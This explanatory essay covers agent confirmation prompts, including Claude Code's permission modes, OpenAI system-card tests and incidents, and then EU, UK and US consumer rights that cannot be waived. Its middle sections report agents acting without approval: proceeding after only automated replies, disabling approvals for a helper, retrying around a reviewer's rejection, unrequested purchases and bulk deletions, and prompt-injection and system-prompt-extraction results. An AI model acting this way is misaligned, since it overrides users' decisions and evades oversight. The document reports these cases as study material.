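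- reading files outside the working folders, if someone has turned on a setting that blocks it

Most of these stops exist because the user or the employer, rather than Anthropic, wrote a rule or turned on a setting, which bypassPermissions does not override. The deletion rule and the safeguards on messages between sessions apply even to people who didn't ask for them, but neither would stop a purchase or an email to a hotel guest.

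The third item on the list could force a confirmation for purchases. Outside services can connect to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools, and the maker of a tool can mark it as requiring user interaction. If a booking company marked its payment tool this way, Claude Code would not approve a payment automatically, even in bypassPermissions mode. The user could not remove the seller's confirmation by changing modes or adding a rule that allows the tool.

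### The rule for critical deletions

A critical path is a location that would probably be disastrous to delete. In the September edition, the term covers the root of the file system, which contains everything else, and the folders directly beneath it. It also covers the user's home folder, the main folders of a Windows drive, and the agent's working folder and every folder that contains it. The rule applies to `rm` and `rmdir`, two standard commands for deleting files and folders.

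Programmers often write commands that delete everything inside a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable is empty, the command deletes from the root of the file system instead, so Claude Code also treats such commands as critical deletions, even when the intended folder is unimportant. It looks for deletions hidden inside other commands too.

Claude Code asks the user to confirm any deletion it recognises as critical, whatever permissions the user has given in advance, including permission for every `rm` command. Anthropic describes this rule as a circuit breaker that guards against model error. The rule protects against very little else, so an agent in bypassPermissions mode that was told to delete a subfolder of old travel files would do it without asking, because the subfolder is not critical. The November edition adds that the check can miss some commands, that other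 programs can delete the same folders, and that the check does not replace a sandbox.

The rule requires a separate decision about each recognised deletion at the moment of action, but it doesn't guarantee that a person makes that decision. In the modes that ask, users can install a script that answers permission prompts, including the one this rule triggers.

By November, Anthropic had also addressed the case where no user is present. In auto mode and bypassPermissions, the terminal prompt to confirm a critical deletion has a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the deletion and the agent continues with something else. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further critical deletions without prompting until the user sends a new message. An unattended agent can therefore keep working with the protection still in place, whereas a confirmation that waits indefinitely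 would hold it up until someone answered.

Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code's software face a version of the same problem. Anthropic lists six steps for deciding each action: the developer's own scripts, rules that forbid, rules that require a question, the permission mode, rules that allow, and a final function that can ask the user or decide in some other way. If an earlier step approves an action, it usually never reaches that function. A developer who put "ask before any payment" there and then selected the bypassPermissions mode would normally see the payment go through with no question. Anthropic warns about this and advises developers to put such checks in the first step, which runs in every mode. A script in that step can forbid a critical deletion but cannot approve one in advance.

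### How the list changed during 2026

Anthropic has both added and removed stops that apply even in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 17 April several more macOS system folders began to count as dangerous to delete, even for users who had allowed deletion commands in general. Matins (2026), a digest of software changes, reported on 1 May that the mode no longer asked before writing to protected paths and kept a safety net only for "catastrophic removal commands".

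The 25 May edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists only two protected targets in bypassPermissions, the mode with the most autonomy: the root of the file system and the home folder. In early June, Anthropic (2026) announced a new confirmation prompt before the agent writes files that can later run code, such as those a terminal loads at startup. The prompt applied in every mode except bypassPermissions, so the gap between that mode and the others grew.

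By 23 September, the documentation had the six-item list and the much longer definition of a critical path. Some of the additions may describe existing checks rather than new ones. The September page mentions no way to turn off one confirmation for deletions, so a user of bypassPermissions could conclude that it would remain whatever they chose.

The edition of 24 November repeats that Claude Code does not automatically approve the listed actions in any mode, but adds an exception: "you can turn off the prompt for dangerous rm commands in bypassPermissions mode". With that prompt off, a command that deletes the user's entire home folder can run without confirmation. The deletion rule, which had looked mandatory in September, was now a default rule that users could remove by making two separate choices.

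Anthropic's opt-out works only in bypassPermissions, and not in the desktop app or the chat panel of the VS Code editor. Claude Code ignores it in a settings file, which presumably prevents someone else's project from enabling it unnoticed. It also has no effect in a session that the agent starts from within another session, although Anthropic cautions against relying on that limit for security. The prompt can also stay on if the user has written a rule that forbids certain commands or requires confirmation for them. Anthropic advises using the opt-out only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

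Anthropic tightened the rule in auto mode while relaxing it in bypassPermissions. In September, the classifier in auto mode decided whether a critical deletion could go ahead. By late November, the default was to ask the user in the terminal, with the countdown, and to deny the deletion elsewhere.

The opt-out also does not lift one ban. Where the user has enabled PowerShell, a Microsoft command language, Claude Code refuses in every mode, without asking, to run PowerShell's deletion command, `Remove-Item`, on system folders or the home folder. An agent that tries to delete the home folder therefore meets either a confirmation that the user can turn off or an outright ban, depending on which command language it uses.

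Anthropic's release notes for November show how quickly a vendor can change a stop. On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) made Claude Code ask before sending the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, the company replaced the question with a refusal that covers only one unusual type of command, so that other commands and scheduled tasks would no longer halt. The same update lets add-ons called mods use tools without a permission prompt, even if the user has written a rule that requires one. Only rules that forbid a tool, and an organisation's policies, still apply to mods.

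## Do agents ask when they should, and do people catch mistakes?

A confirmation can prevent a mistake only if the agent recognises that its next action needs one and the user notices that the action is wrong. In tests OpenAI has run repeatedly since 2025, its agents ask before nearly every purchase but are less reliable with other actions and with tasks designed to mislead them. There is less direct evidence about users, most of it from programmers and from studies of computer warnings.

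### How often OpenAI's agents asked in 2025

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI measured how often the agent went wrong without safeguards. It ran 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. In those cases, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong item for a food delivery, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

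OpenAI tested the confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It reported that Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it (its "recall"), so it missed about one in twelve.

OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If an agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time and confirmations prevent 90% of the harm, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about, assuming both figures describe the same kinds of error. That rate seems optimistic for someone answering on a phone while doing other things.

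In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and repeated the test. It reported that recall rose to 94% and that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives 91.0% for Operator's successor. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test. The card lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly below the figures OpenAI published earlier. The test or its scoring had probably changed, so a gap of one or two points between these agents means little.

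ChatGPT agent did much better on the actions that OpenAI considered critical. It asked before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it could easily have given away sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight.

Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Early accounts of Operator describe it as asking readily, sometimes several times in one task. OpenAI seems to have been trying to limit this. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison quotes the standing instructions that the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted from Operator. They required the agent to confirm before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions and messages,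 but told it not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

Prohibitions that rely on training can fail, just as confirmations can. In a test by OpenAI, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the account transfers and other high-stakes financial tasks that it was supposed to refuse. The o3 version of Operator refused 98%. This test used different tasks from the confirmation test, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, users could not assume that an agent was less likely to make a forbidden transfer than to make a purchase without confirmation.

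### Confirmation tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has the closest equivalent to the 2025 figures, with separate scores for financial transactions, high-stakes communication and a general category.

| Agent or model | General confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
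| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given separately |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, in the April 2026 card | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The general score has stayed in the low nineties while the models have improved greatly at other things, though the test sets may differ between the years. Part of the gap between that score and a perfect one may come from disagreement about when an agent should ask. A payment is easy to define, but people could reasonably disagree about whether an agent should ask before it moves an appointment by half an hour.

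That card has no separate column for deletions. OpenAI instead reports a test of whether the model avoids destroying data by accident, in which GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, up from 0.76 for the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex. A harder test used long sessions in which the agent had to undo its own changes without touching the user's. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases and reversed exactly the right changes in 52%. Part of the difficulty here is knowing whose work the agent is about to remove, so a rule to ask before deleting the user's files does not help much if the agent believes the files are its own.

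By September, OpenAI had added a test that counted what went wrong rather than how often the agent asked. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested several models in realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop for the user's approval. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

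| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions and a little over a third of Astra's. Astra was already more careful, so the policy had less to prevent. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its data-leak rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which may be chance.

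With the policy in place, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, whereas GPT-5.5 had asked before every payment in April. This is most likely because Astra's tasks were harder. An agent can reliably stop at a button marked "Pay now" and still misjudge what the user has authorised when the instructions are vague. Astra's tests were deliberately adversarial, so 4.3% is not an estimate of how often it makes unauthorised transactions in ordinary use.

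OpenAI also reported that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Such comparisons between companies are rare, and this one comes from one of the companies compared.

### Asking, and then waiting for the answer

An agent can ask for permission at the right moment and still go ahead without the user's answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed this in simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI published the findings in the Astra card. In the simulation, Astra had already failed at the task and had internet access that someone appeared to have left on by accident. It often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions. It sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

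Attacking software is very different from booking hotels, and Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have behaved differently in a real one. But the same failure could occur with a purchase if the surrounding software did not hold the payment until a person replied.

An agent can also turn off confirmations that a person would otherwise have received. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and used a monitoring system to look for serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking. The system flagged 34 cases, or 0.063%. In one, the user had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, code and task connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it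 to run. The user had not asked for such broad permissions and would presumably have learned that approvals were off only after the helper did something unexpected.

OpenAI has also tested what agents do after a refusal, though the refusals came from software rather than a person. In one test, a reviewing model rejected an action and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command. Astra never did. When the obstacle was an access error or a content restriction, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but a user who declines a hotel booking would not expect the agent to look for another way to book the room.

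The most direct test of whether a user's instructions can switch off confirmations involved dots, always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. A dot has its own computer and browser, works on recurring tasks and follows up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, initially found problems with how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and repeated some of the tests. The changes worked in the scenarios it tried, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission and to work entirely alone. OpenAI adds that the remaining attacks typically needed significant preparation together with either advanced techniques or a highly permissive prompt. Broad instructions from the user could therefore still make an attack easier.

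Agents that run for weeks also have to keep track of what the user allowed for each task. In a test of changing permissions, dots passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed a permission. They did worse when they had to infer the limits from context over a series of related tasks. Moderate oversteps occurred in 8.6% of samples with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. One example of such an overstep is carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. None caused severe harm, but the longer series would be closer to how people use an always-on assistant.

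### Purchases and deletions without permission

In February 2025, weeks after Operator's release, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked the agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for about $31, including fees, without asking him first, even though its instructions required a confirmation before it submitted a purchase. Fowler had asked only for a search, so nothing in his request could have counted as pre-approval. The mistake is unsurprising, since Operator had failed to ask in 8% of OpenAI's test cases.

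A year later, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the software condensed the long conversation to save space, which dropped the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

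Operator had its rule but did not apply it, whereas OpenClaw lost its rule when the conversation was condensed, because the rule existed only as a sentence in that conversation. A fixed check in the software that deletes messages would have remained in place. Google evidently expects some failures like Operator's, since it warns auto browse users that Gemini may complete a purchase without their permission.

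Neither case shows how often such incidents happen. People publicise a surprising purchase but not the times an agent asked properly, and users may never notice some wrongly deleted emails.

### Hostile instructions

A confirmation is also supposed to catch actions that an attacker has planted. Attack tests measure how often an agent would attempt such an action, either by asking the user to approve it or by carrying it out without asking. When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, nearly a quarter of its test attacks succeeded without the new defences and about one in nine succeeded with them. By the end of that year, it reported a success rate of around 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The tests were not identical, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

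OpenAI's models have improved too. In 2025, ChatGPT agent resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, but only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data. The older o3 version of Operator had resisted 75% of those attacks. By September 2026, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, compared with 96.23% for Sol.

Such percentages understate the risk because attackers can try more than once. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. An attacker who plants the same text on thousands of pages can make many more than 15 attempts.

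Dots resisted more persistent attacks. In 100 runs, OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of which contained attacks, and no attack succeeded. The attacking model had access to the confirmation policy and could imitate realistic senders. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. This was the right behaviour, but it leaves the final decision to a person who may recognise the sender's name and approve the action.

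### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users read the prompts, though it is often taken as a sign that they don't. Users who read every prompt carefully would also approve 93% of them if the agent were right 93% of the time. To find out whether users catch mistakes, a study would have to look only at prompts where the proposed action was wrong.

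Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new Claude Code users let the agent approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for several hundred sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is sensible when the program can be corrected, but it would not work for a payment that takes one click or an agent that runs while its user is asleep.

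Controlled experiments suggest the timing of a question matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared agents that ask for confirmation only at the end of a task with agents that also ask at chosen points along the way. The researchers chose those points with a model that balances time spent checking against time spent redoing work after an error. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate confirmations, and tasks took about 14% less time with them. This supports fewer, well-placed questions, although the study measured time rather than money lost, and participants knew they were there to find mistakes.

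In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants could edit the agent's plan and then take part in carrying it out. Their involvement helped in some cases, but they could be led to trust a wrong plan because it looked plausible. Hotel confirmations have the same weakness, since a user can easily spot a price of $6,000 but may not notice that the right hotel is booked for the wrong weekend.

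Repetition makes the problem worse because people respond less to something they see again and again, an effect called habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over five days as they viewed repeated computer warnings. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment on people's phones, participants heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

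People do heed some warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate. Firefox users continued past only a third of certificate warnings. The design of a warning and how often users see it therefore seem to matter a great deal. An agent's confirmation has a disadvantage that a security warning lacks, because the user asked for the task and expects to say yes.

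### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple calculation puts the two halves together. A confirmation is worth its interruption when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the user notices if it is, L the loss that stopping the action would avoid, and c the cost to the user of being asked. The left side is the average loss that one question prevents.

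The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the agent gets 5% of purchases wrong, an attentive user notices 80% of those errors, and answering a confirmation takes time and attention worth 50 cents. One purchase is a $40 order that the shop will take back, so a mistake loses the user $10 in postage and trouble. The other is a $600 prepaid hotel room with no refund.

| Purchase | p | d | L | Average loss prevented | Worth asking at c = $0.50? |
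|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 returnable order, attentive user | 5% | 80% | $10 | $0.40 | No |
| $600 prepaid room, attentive user | 5% | 80% | $600 | $24.00 | Yes |
| $40 returnable order, habituated user | 5% | 10% | $10 | $0.05 | No |
| $600 prepaid room, habituated user | 5% | 10% | $600 | $3.00 | Yes |

Habituation removes seven-eighths of the benefit, but asking about the room is still worthwhile. At these values, the user would only have to notice one error in 60 to justify the question. Confirmations are therefore often worth having for expensive, irreversible purchases, even if users usually just click yes.

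The result also depends on the other numbers. If a remote agent's question holds up the task for hours, c might be $5, and the habituated user would be better off without the question. The same is true if the agent improves until it gets only 0.5% of bookings wrong. With d at 10%, a question about the room then prevents an average loss of 30 cents, which is less than c even if c is back at 50 cents. A confirmation that was clearly worthwhile for Operator may not be for a much better model, unless the company can also get users to read it.

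The value of a question also depends on the other questions the agent asks, because each unnecessary one can lower d, the chance that the user notices a mistake, for the next. Suppose frequent questions about small orders reduce the chance of noticing a wrong hotel booking from 80% to 40%. The average loss prevented by the hotel question then falls from $24 to $12. The questions about small orders therefore cost the user $12 per hotel booking, on top of 50 cents per interruption. An agent that skips the question about the $40 order may protect its user better than one that asks about everything.

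The formula also includes only the user's loss. An email to the wrong person can harm its recipient or someone mentioned in it, so a user who weighs only their own inconvenience would set L too low. In an attack, p is not a stable error rate, because a hostile page can make a wrong action much more likely just when the user expects an ordinary one.

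## Which consumer rights cannot be signed away, and why?

Lawmakers have long had to decide whether a protection should apply to people who don't want it. A buyer may be willing to give up the right to cancel a purchase, perhaps for a discount or because a salesperson is waiting for a signature. If the law makes that right mandatory, the buyer keeps it even after signing a waiver.

### The European right to withdraw

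The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU*, 2011) gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from most contracts they make at a distance, such as online or by telephone, or away from the trader's premises. If the user in the hotel example also orders a suitcase, the 14 days begin when it arrives, so the user can inspect it first. If the user withdraws, the trader must refund the price and standard delivery within 14 days, but may wait until it receives the suitcase or proof of posting. The user usually pays the return postage, and also pays for any loss in value from handling the suitcase more than an inspection requires.

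The right binds traders, meaning anyone who sells in the course of business, and protects individuals who buy for purposes outside their work. Under Article 25, consumers "may not waive" their rights where the law of an EU country governs the contract. Any term that directly or indirectly waives or restricts those rights does not bind them. A buyer who accepts a shop's "no returns" condition can still send the suitcase back, even if they knowingly agreed to it in return for a discount.

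If a trader does not tell consumers about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period lasts up to 12 months longer. Member states must also set penalties. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

The right of withdrawal has many exceptions. It does not cover goods that spoil quickly or that the trader made to the buyer's specifications, sealed software and hygiene products once the buyer has broken the seal, or purchases at a public auction. It also excludes accommodation, car hire, catering and leisure services for a specific date, so a guest who booked the prepaid hotel room for the wrong weekend cannot use the directive to cancel. This exception is understandable, since the hotel may not find another guest at the last minute. But it means that European law lets the buyer undo the purchase of the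 suitcase, which is fairly easy to resell, and not the purchase of the room.

A right that nobody can waive may still go unused if it is hard to exercise. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell to consumers through websites or apps have had to provide a prominent online withdrawal function (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The consumer first selects "withdraw from contract here" and then "confirm withdrawal" (Mondaq). The second step is meant to prevent accidental withdrawals (Lexgo, *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*). Consumers can still withdraw by email or with a form. The Council of the European Union (2023) justified the function by arguing that leaving a contract should not be more burdensome than entering it.

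### Faulty goods, doorstep sales and bank transfers

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a comparable ban for a different kind of right, the right to goods that are of satisfactory quality, fit for their purpose and as described. Under section 31, any part of a contract term that would remove or reduce the trader's responsibility for supplying such goods does not bind the buyer. If a single clause limits liability for faults and also sets the delivery charge, the buyer can ignore the limit but still owes the charge.

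The official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* explain that section 31 also covers terms that make the rights harder or less attractive to use. For example, a shop could not get around the ban by accepting complaints only in person at a distant head office. Section 57, which Better Regulation reproduces, extends the idea to services, so a trader cannot exclude liability for failing to work with reasonable care and skill.

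In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule has since the 1970s let buyers cancel a door-to-door sale until midnight of the third business day after the sale. Under the eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, the seller must tell the buyer about this right aloud, provide two copies of a cancellation form in the language of the sales talk, and refund the buyer within ten business days of a valid cancellation. The seller may not pass the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight of the fifth business day, which prevents a third party from demanding payment for a sale the buyer has already cancelled.

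The American Cooling-Off Rule treats waivers more severely than the European directive does. Article 25 of the directive makes a waiver ineffective, but under the American rule a seller commits an unfair and deceptive practice just by putting one in the contract, even if no buyer ever tries to cancel. This helps because a buyer who reads "no cancellations" may believe it and never try to cancel, even when the term is void.

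The rule is much narrower, however. Since 2015 it has covered sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary locations, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015). It excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and it doesn't cover ordinary online orders, which involve no seller at the door. An American who orders the suitcase from a website depends on the shop's own returns policy.

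The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects people in the United States when money leaves their bank accounts electronically. If a customer reports an error, such as a transfer by a thief, the bank must investigate promptly and correct any error within one business day of confirming it. The law also limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the bank cannot raise that limit for carelessness, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

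The Act's ban on waivers, in the United States Code's *Waiver of rights* (2024), covers any agreement between a consumer and "any other person", so it applies to more than the customer's contract with the bank. Some payment networks have required customers to report an error within 60 days of the transaction, but the law allows 60 days from when the bank sends the statement showing the error. The networks' shorter deadline does not release the bank from its duties. Consumers may waive rights under the Act only when settling a dispute. By then, unlike when they opened the account, they know what has gone wrong and roughly what the claim is worth.

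### Rights that consumers can give up under strict conditions

A consumer who buys a travel guide as a download can lose the right of withdrawal before the 14 days end. Article 16(m) sets three conditions for paid downloads. The consumer must expressly agree that the supply may begin during the withdrawal period and acknowledge that this ends the right. The trader must confirm both in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. Without this exception, a consumer could read the whole guide and then claim a refund.

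If a trader skips any of these steps, the consumer can withdraw and owes nothing for the download, even after reading it. This European Union rule gives traders, who know it, a strong reason to explain it to consumers, who probably do not. The consent is often a box to tick at the checkout, and a consumer who ticks it with every download may well stop reading it. The three conditions therefore ensure that the trader presents the choice, but not that the consumer thinks about it.

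American mortgage law makes a waiver much harder. Homeowners who borrow against their main home, other than to buy it, generally have three business days to cancel (rescission). The lender may not pay out the money during that time, except into escrow, where a third party holds it. The eCFR's *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission* allows borrowers to waive the right if they need the loan for a genuine personal financial emergency. They must write a dated statement that describes the emergency and specifically waives the right. Everyone entitled to cancel must sign it, although any one of them can cancel the loan for all.

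The regulation prohibits printed waiver forms. If lenders could supply one, it would probably end up in the stack of papers every borrower signs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Application of Certain Provisions in the TILA-RESPA Integrated Disclosure Rule* (2020), a notice issued during the pandemic, applied the same ban to electronic documents, so a lender could not slip a completed waiver into a batch of online disclosures. The borrower has to do some of the writing, which makes it harder to give up the right without noticing.

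These conditions can also hurt borrowers who really need the money. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1026.23*, a signed waiver does not automatically protect the lender from liability for failing to provide the right. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Five things you need to know* (2020) reported that lenders had hesitated to honour waivers even in possible emergencies, partly because the official guidance gave no examples of one. The Bureau responded that year by confirming that an urgent need for money because of the pandemic could qualify. The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (1993) had temporarily loosened a different condition by allowing printed waiver forms for certain emergency loans.

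The Cooling-Off Rule has a similar exception for buyers who contacted the seller first and need the goods or services for an immediate personal emergency (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), presumably something like a burst pipe. The buyer must write a separate statement, in their own handwriting, that explains the emergency and waives the right to cancel.

| Right | Effect of a standard term that removes it | When the consumer can give it up |
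|---|---|---|
| EU withdrawal from distance and off-premises contracts | Does not bind the consumer | For downloads, after consent, acknowledgement and confirmation; a similar rule covers fully performed services |
| UK rights to goods of proper quality | Does not bind the consumer to the extent that it excludes or restricts liability | Not by a term in the sales contract |
| US cancellation of door-to-door sales | Including it is an unfair and deceptive practice | In an emergency, by a handwritten statement, if the buyer contacted the seller first |
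| US rights over electronic transfers | The agreement may not contain it | When settling a dispute |
| US rescission of some home-secured loans | The lender may not use a printed waiver | In a financial emergency, by a signed statement that describes it |

The law is more willing to allow a waiver where the protection delays something the person urgently needs, which helps explain the emergency exceptions. A buyer who is happy with a suitcase can ignore the right of withdrawal, and the shop can deliver at once because the directive forbids member states from banning performance of the contract during the withdrawal period. The right to rescind a mortgage, however, makes every borrower wait for the money, including those who have no doubts.

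### What kind of rule is this?

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers terms for such rules in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which distinguishes three ways the law can protect an entitlement once it has decided who holds it. Under a property rule, others can take the entitlement only by buying it at a price the holder accepts, as with a house. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent if they pay an amount set by a court or other public body, as when a driver damages someone's car and pays for the repair. An entitlement is inalienable if the law forbids its transfer even when buyer and seller both agree. A consumer's right to withdraw is inalienable in this sense because the consumer cannot give it up in exchange for a discount.

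Calabresi and Melamed offered several possible reasons to make a right inalienable. A sale may harm outsiders who cannot practically take part in the bargain, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours suffer. People may want to bind themselves against temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, or lawmakers may judge that people would choose badly. Inalienability can also shift wealth from one group to another.

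In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called mandatory rules in contract law "immutable" and argued that they are justified only when people inside or outside the contract cannot adequately protect themselves. They also described penalty defaults, which are default rules that lawmakers deliberately set against the interests of one party, usually the better-informed one, so that this party has to reveal information to escape them. The rule for downloads works much like this, because the seller can escape a costly right of withdrawal only by telling the buyer about it. Anyone defending a ban on waivers therefore has to explain why a penalty default would not be enough.

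### Bargaining power and unread terms

Supporters of non-waivable rights often point out that a consumer cannot negotiate with a large company. If the law allowed waivers, every shop would put one in its standard terms, and the buyer could only accept it or not buy.

Economists reasonably reply that even a seller with the power to charge a high price usually earns more by offering terms that buyers value and charging for them. Suppose the right to return a suitcase costs the shop €2 per sale on average and is worth €3 to the average buyer. Even a monopolist does better by including the right and adding €2.50 to the price. Bargaining power therefore explains high prices but not bad terms. A ban on waivers doesn't remove that power, because the seller can still raise the price.

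The reply assumes that buyers know the terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. If suitcase buyers behave similarly, a shop can drop the right to return, cut its price by €2 and attract customers who notice only the price. Its competitors then have to follow. Each buyer saves €2 but loses a right worth €3. No shop needs special power for this to happen, and competition makes it more likely.

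Anthony Kronman argued in *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983) that warranties a seller cannot disclaim rest mainly on economic efficiency and fair distribution, and need not imply that buyers are incapable of running their own lives. That seems right for the British rules on faulty goods, since a buyer who misses a disclaimer on page nine has made no choice about faulty goods, foolish or otherwise.

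The fact that people don't read the small print justifies banning waivers there, but not necessarily banning every waiver. A shop could show two prices side by side, €102 with the right to return and €100 without it, and most buyers would understand the offer. Article 25 forbids such an offer too, and that prohibition needs a different justification.

### Pressure and regret

One reason to make a consumer right unwaivable is that the pressure that produces a purchase can also produce the waiver, which is then weak evidence of a free choice. In doorstep selling, a person may buy an expensive vacuum cleaner mainly to get a persistent salesperson out of the house, and would sign a waiver then for the same reason. Clear wording wouldn't help much, because the pressure comes from the salesperson's presence. When the Federal Trade Commission (2012) reviewed its Cooling-Off Rule for such sales,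 it recalled the complaints that had led to the rule, including complaints about high-pressure selling, and concluded that the rule still served a valuable purpose.

Kronman explained cooling-off periods as a way to protect people when excitement or haste has temporarily disturbed their judgement. He distinguished this from a deeper kind of regret. People are disappointed when a purchase fails to deliver what they hoped for, but they feel regret when their aims have changed so much that they no longer identify with the person who made the agreement. Few people feel such regret about buying a suitcase. Kronman used it to explain why the law refuses to enforce promises that would bind a whole life, such as a promise to work for someone forever.

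Regret is therefore a weaker reason for the right of withdrawal online. The buyer chose when to visit the shop and can close the page at any time. Some websites create pressure with countdown timers or warnings that only one item is left, but the directive also covers purchases made without such pressure. A better explanation is that online buyers can't examine the goods before they pay. But a well-informed adult can sensibly accept that lack of information. For example, someone ordering a third suitcase of the same model would learn little about it during the withdrawal period.

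The ban on waivers does at least apply when the problem arises. Article 25 only stops buyers from giving up the right before delivery, when they have to guess whether they will want it. Once the suitcase arrives, they can see whether they like it, and those who do give up the right by keeping it.

### Effects on other people

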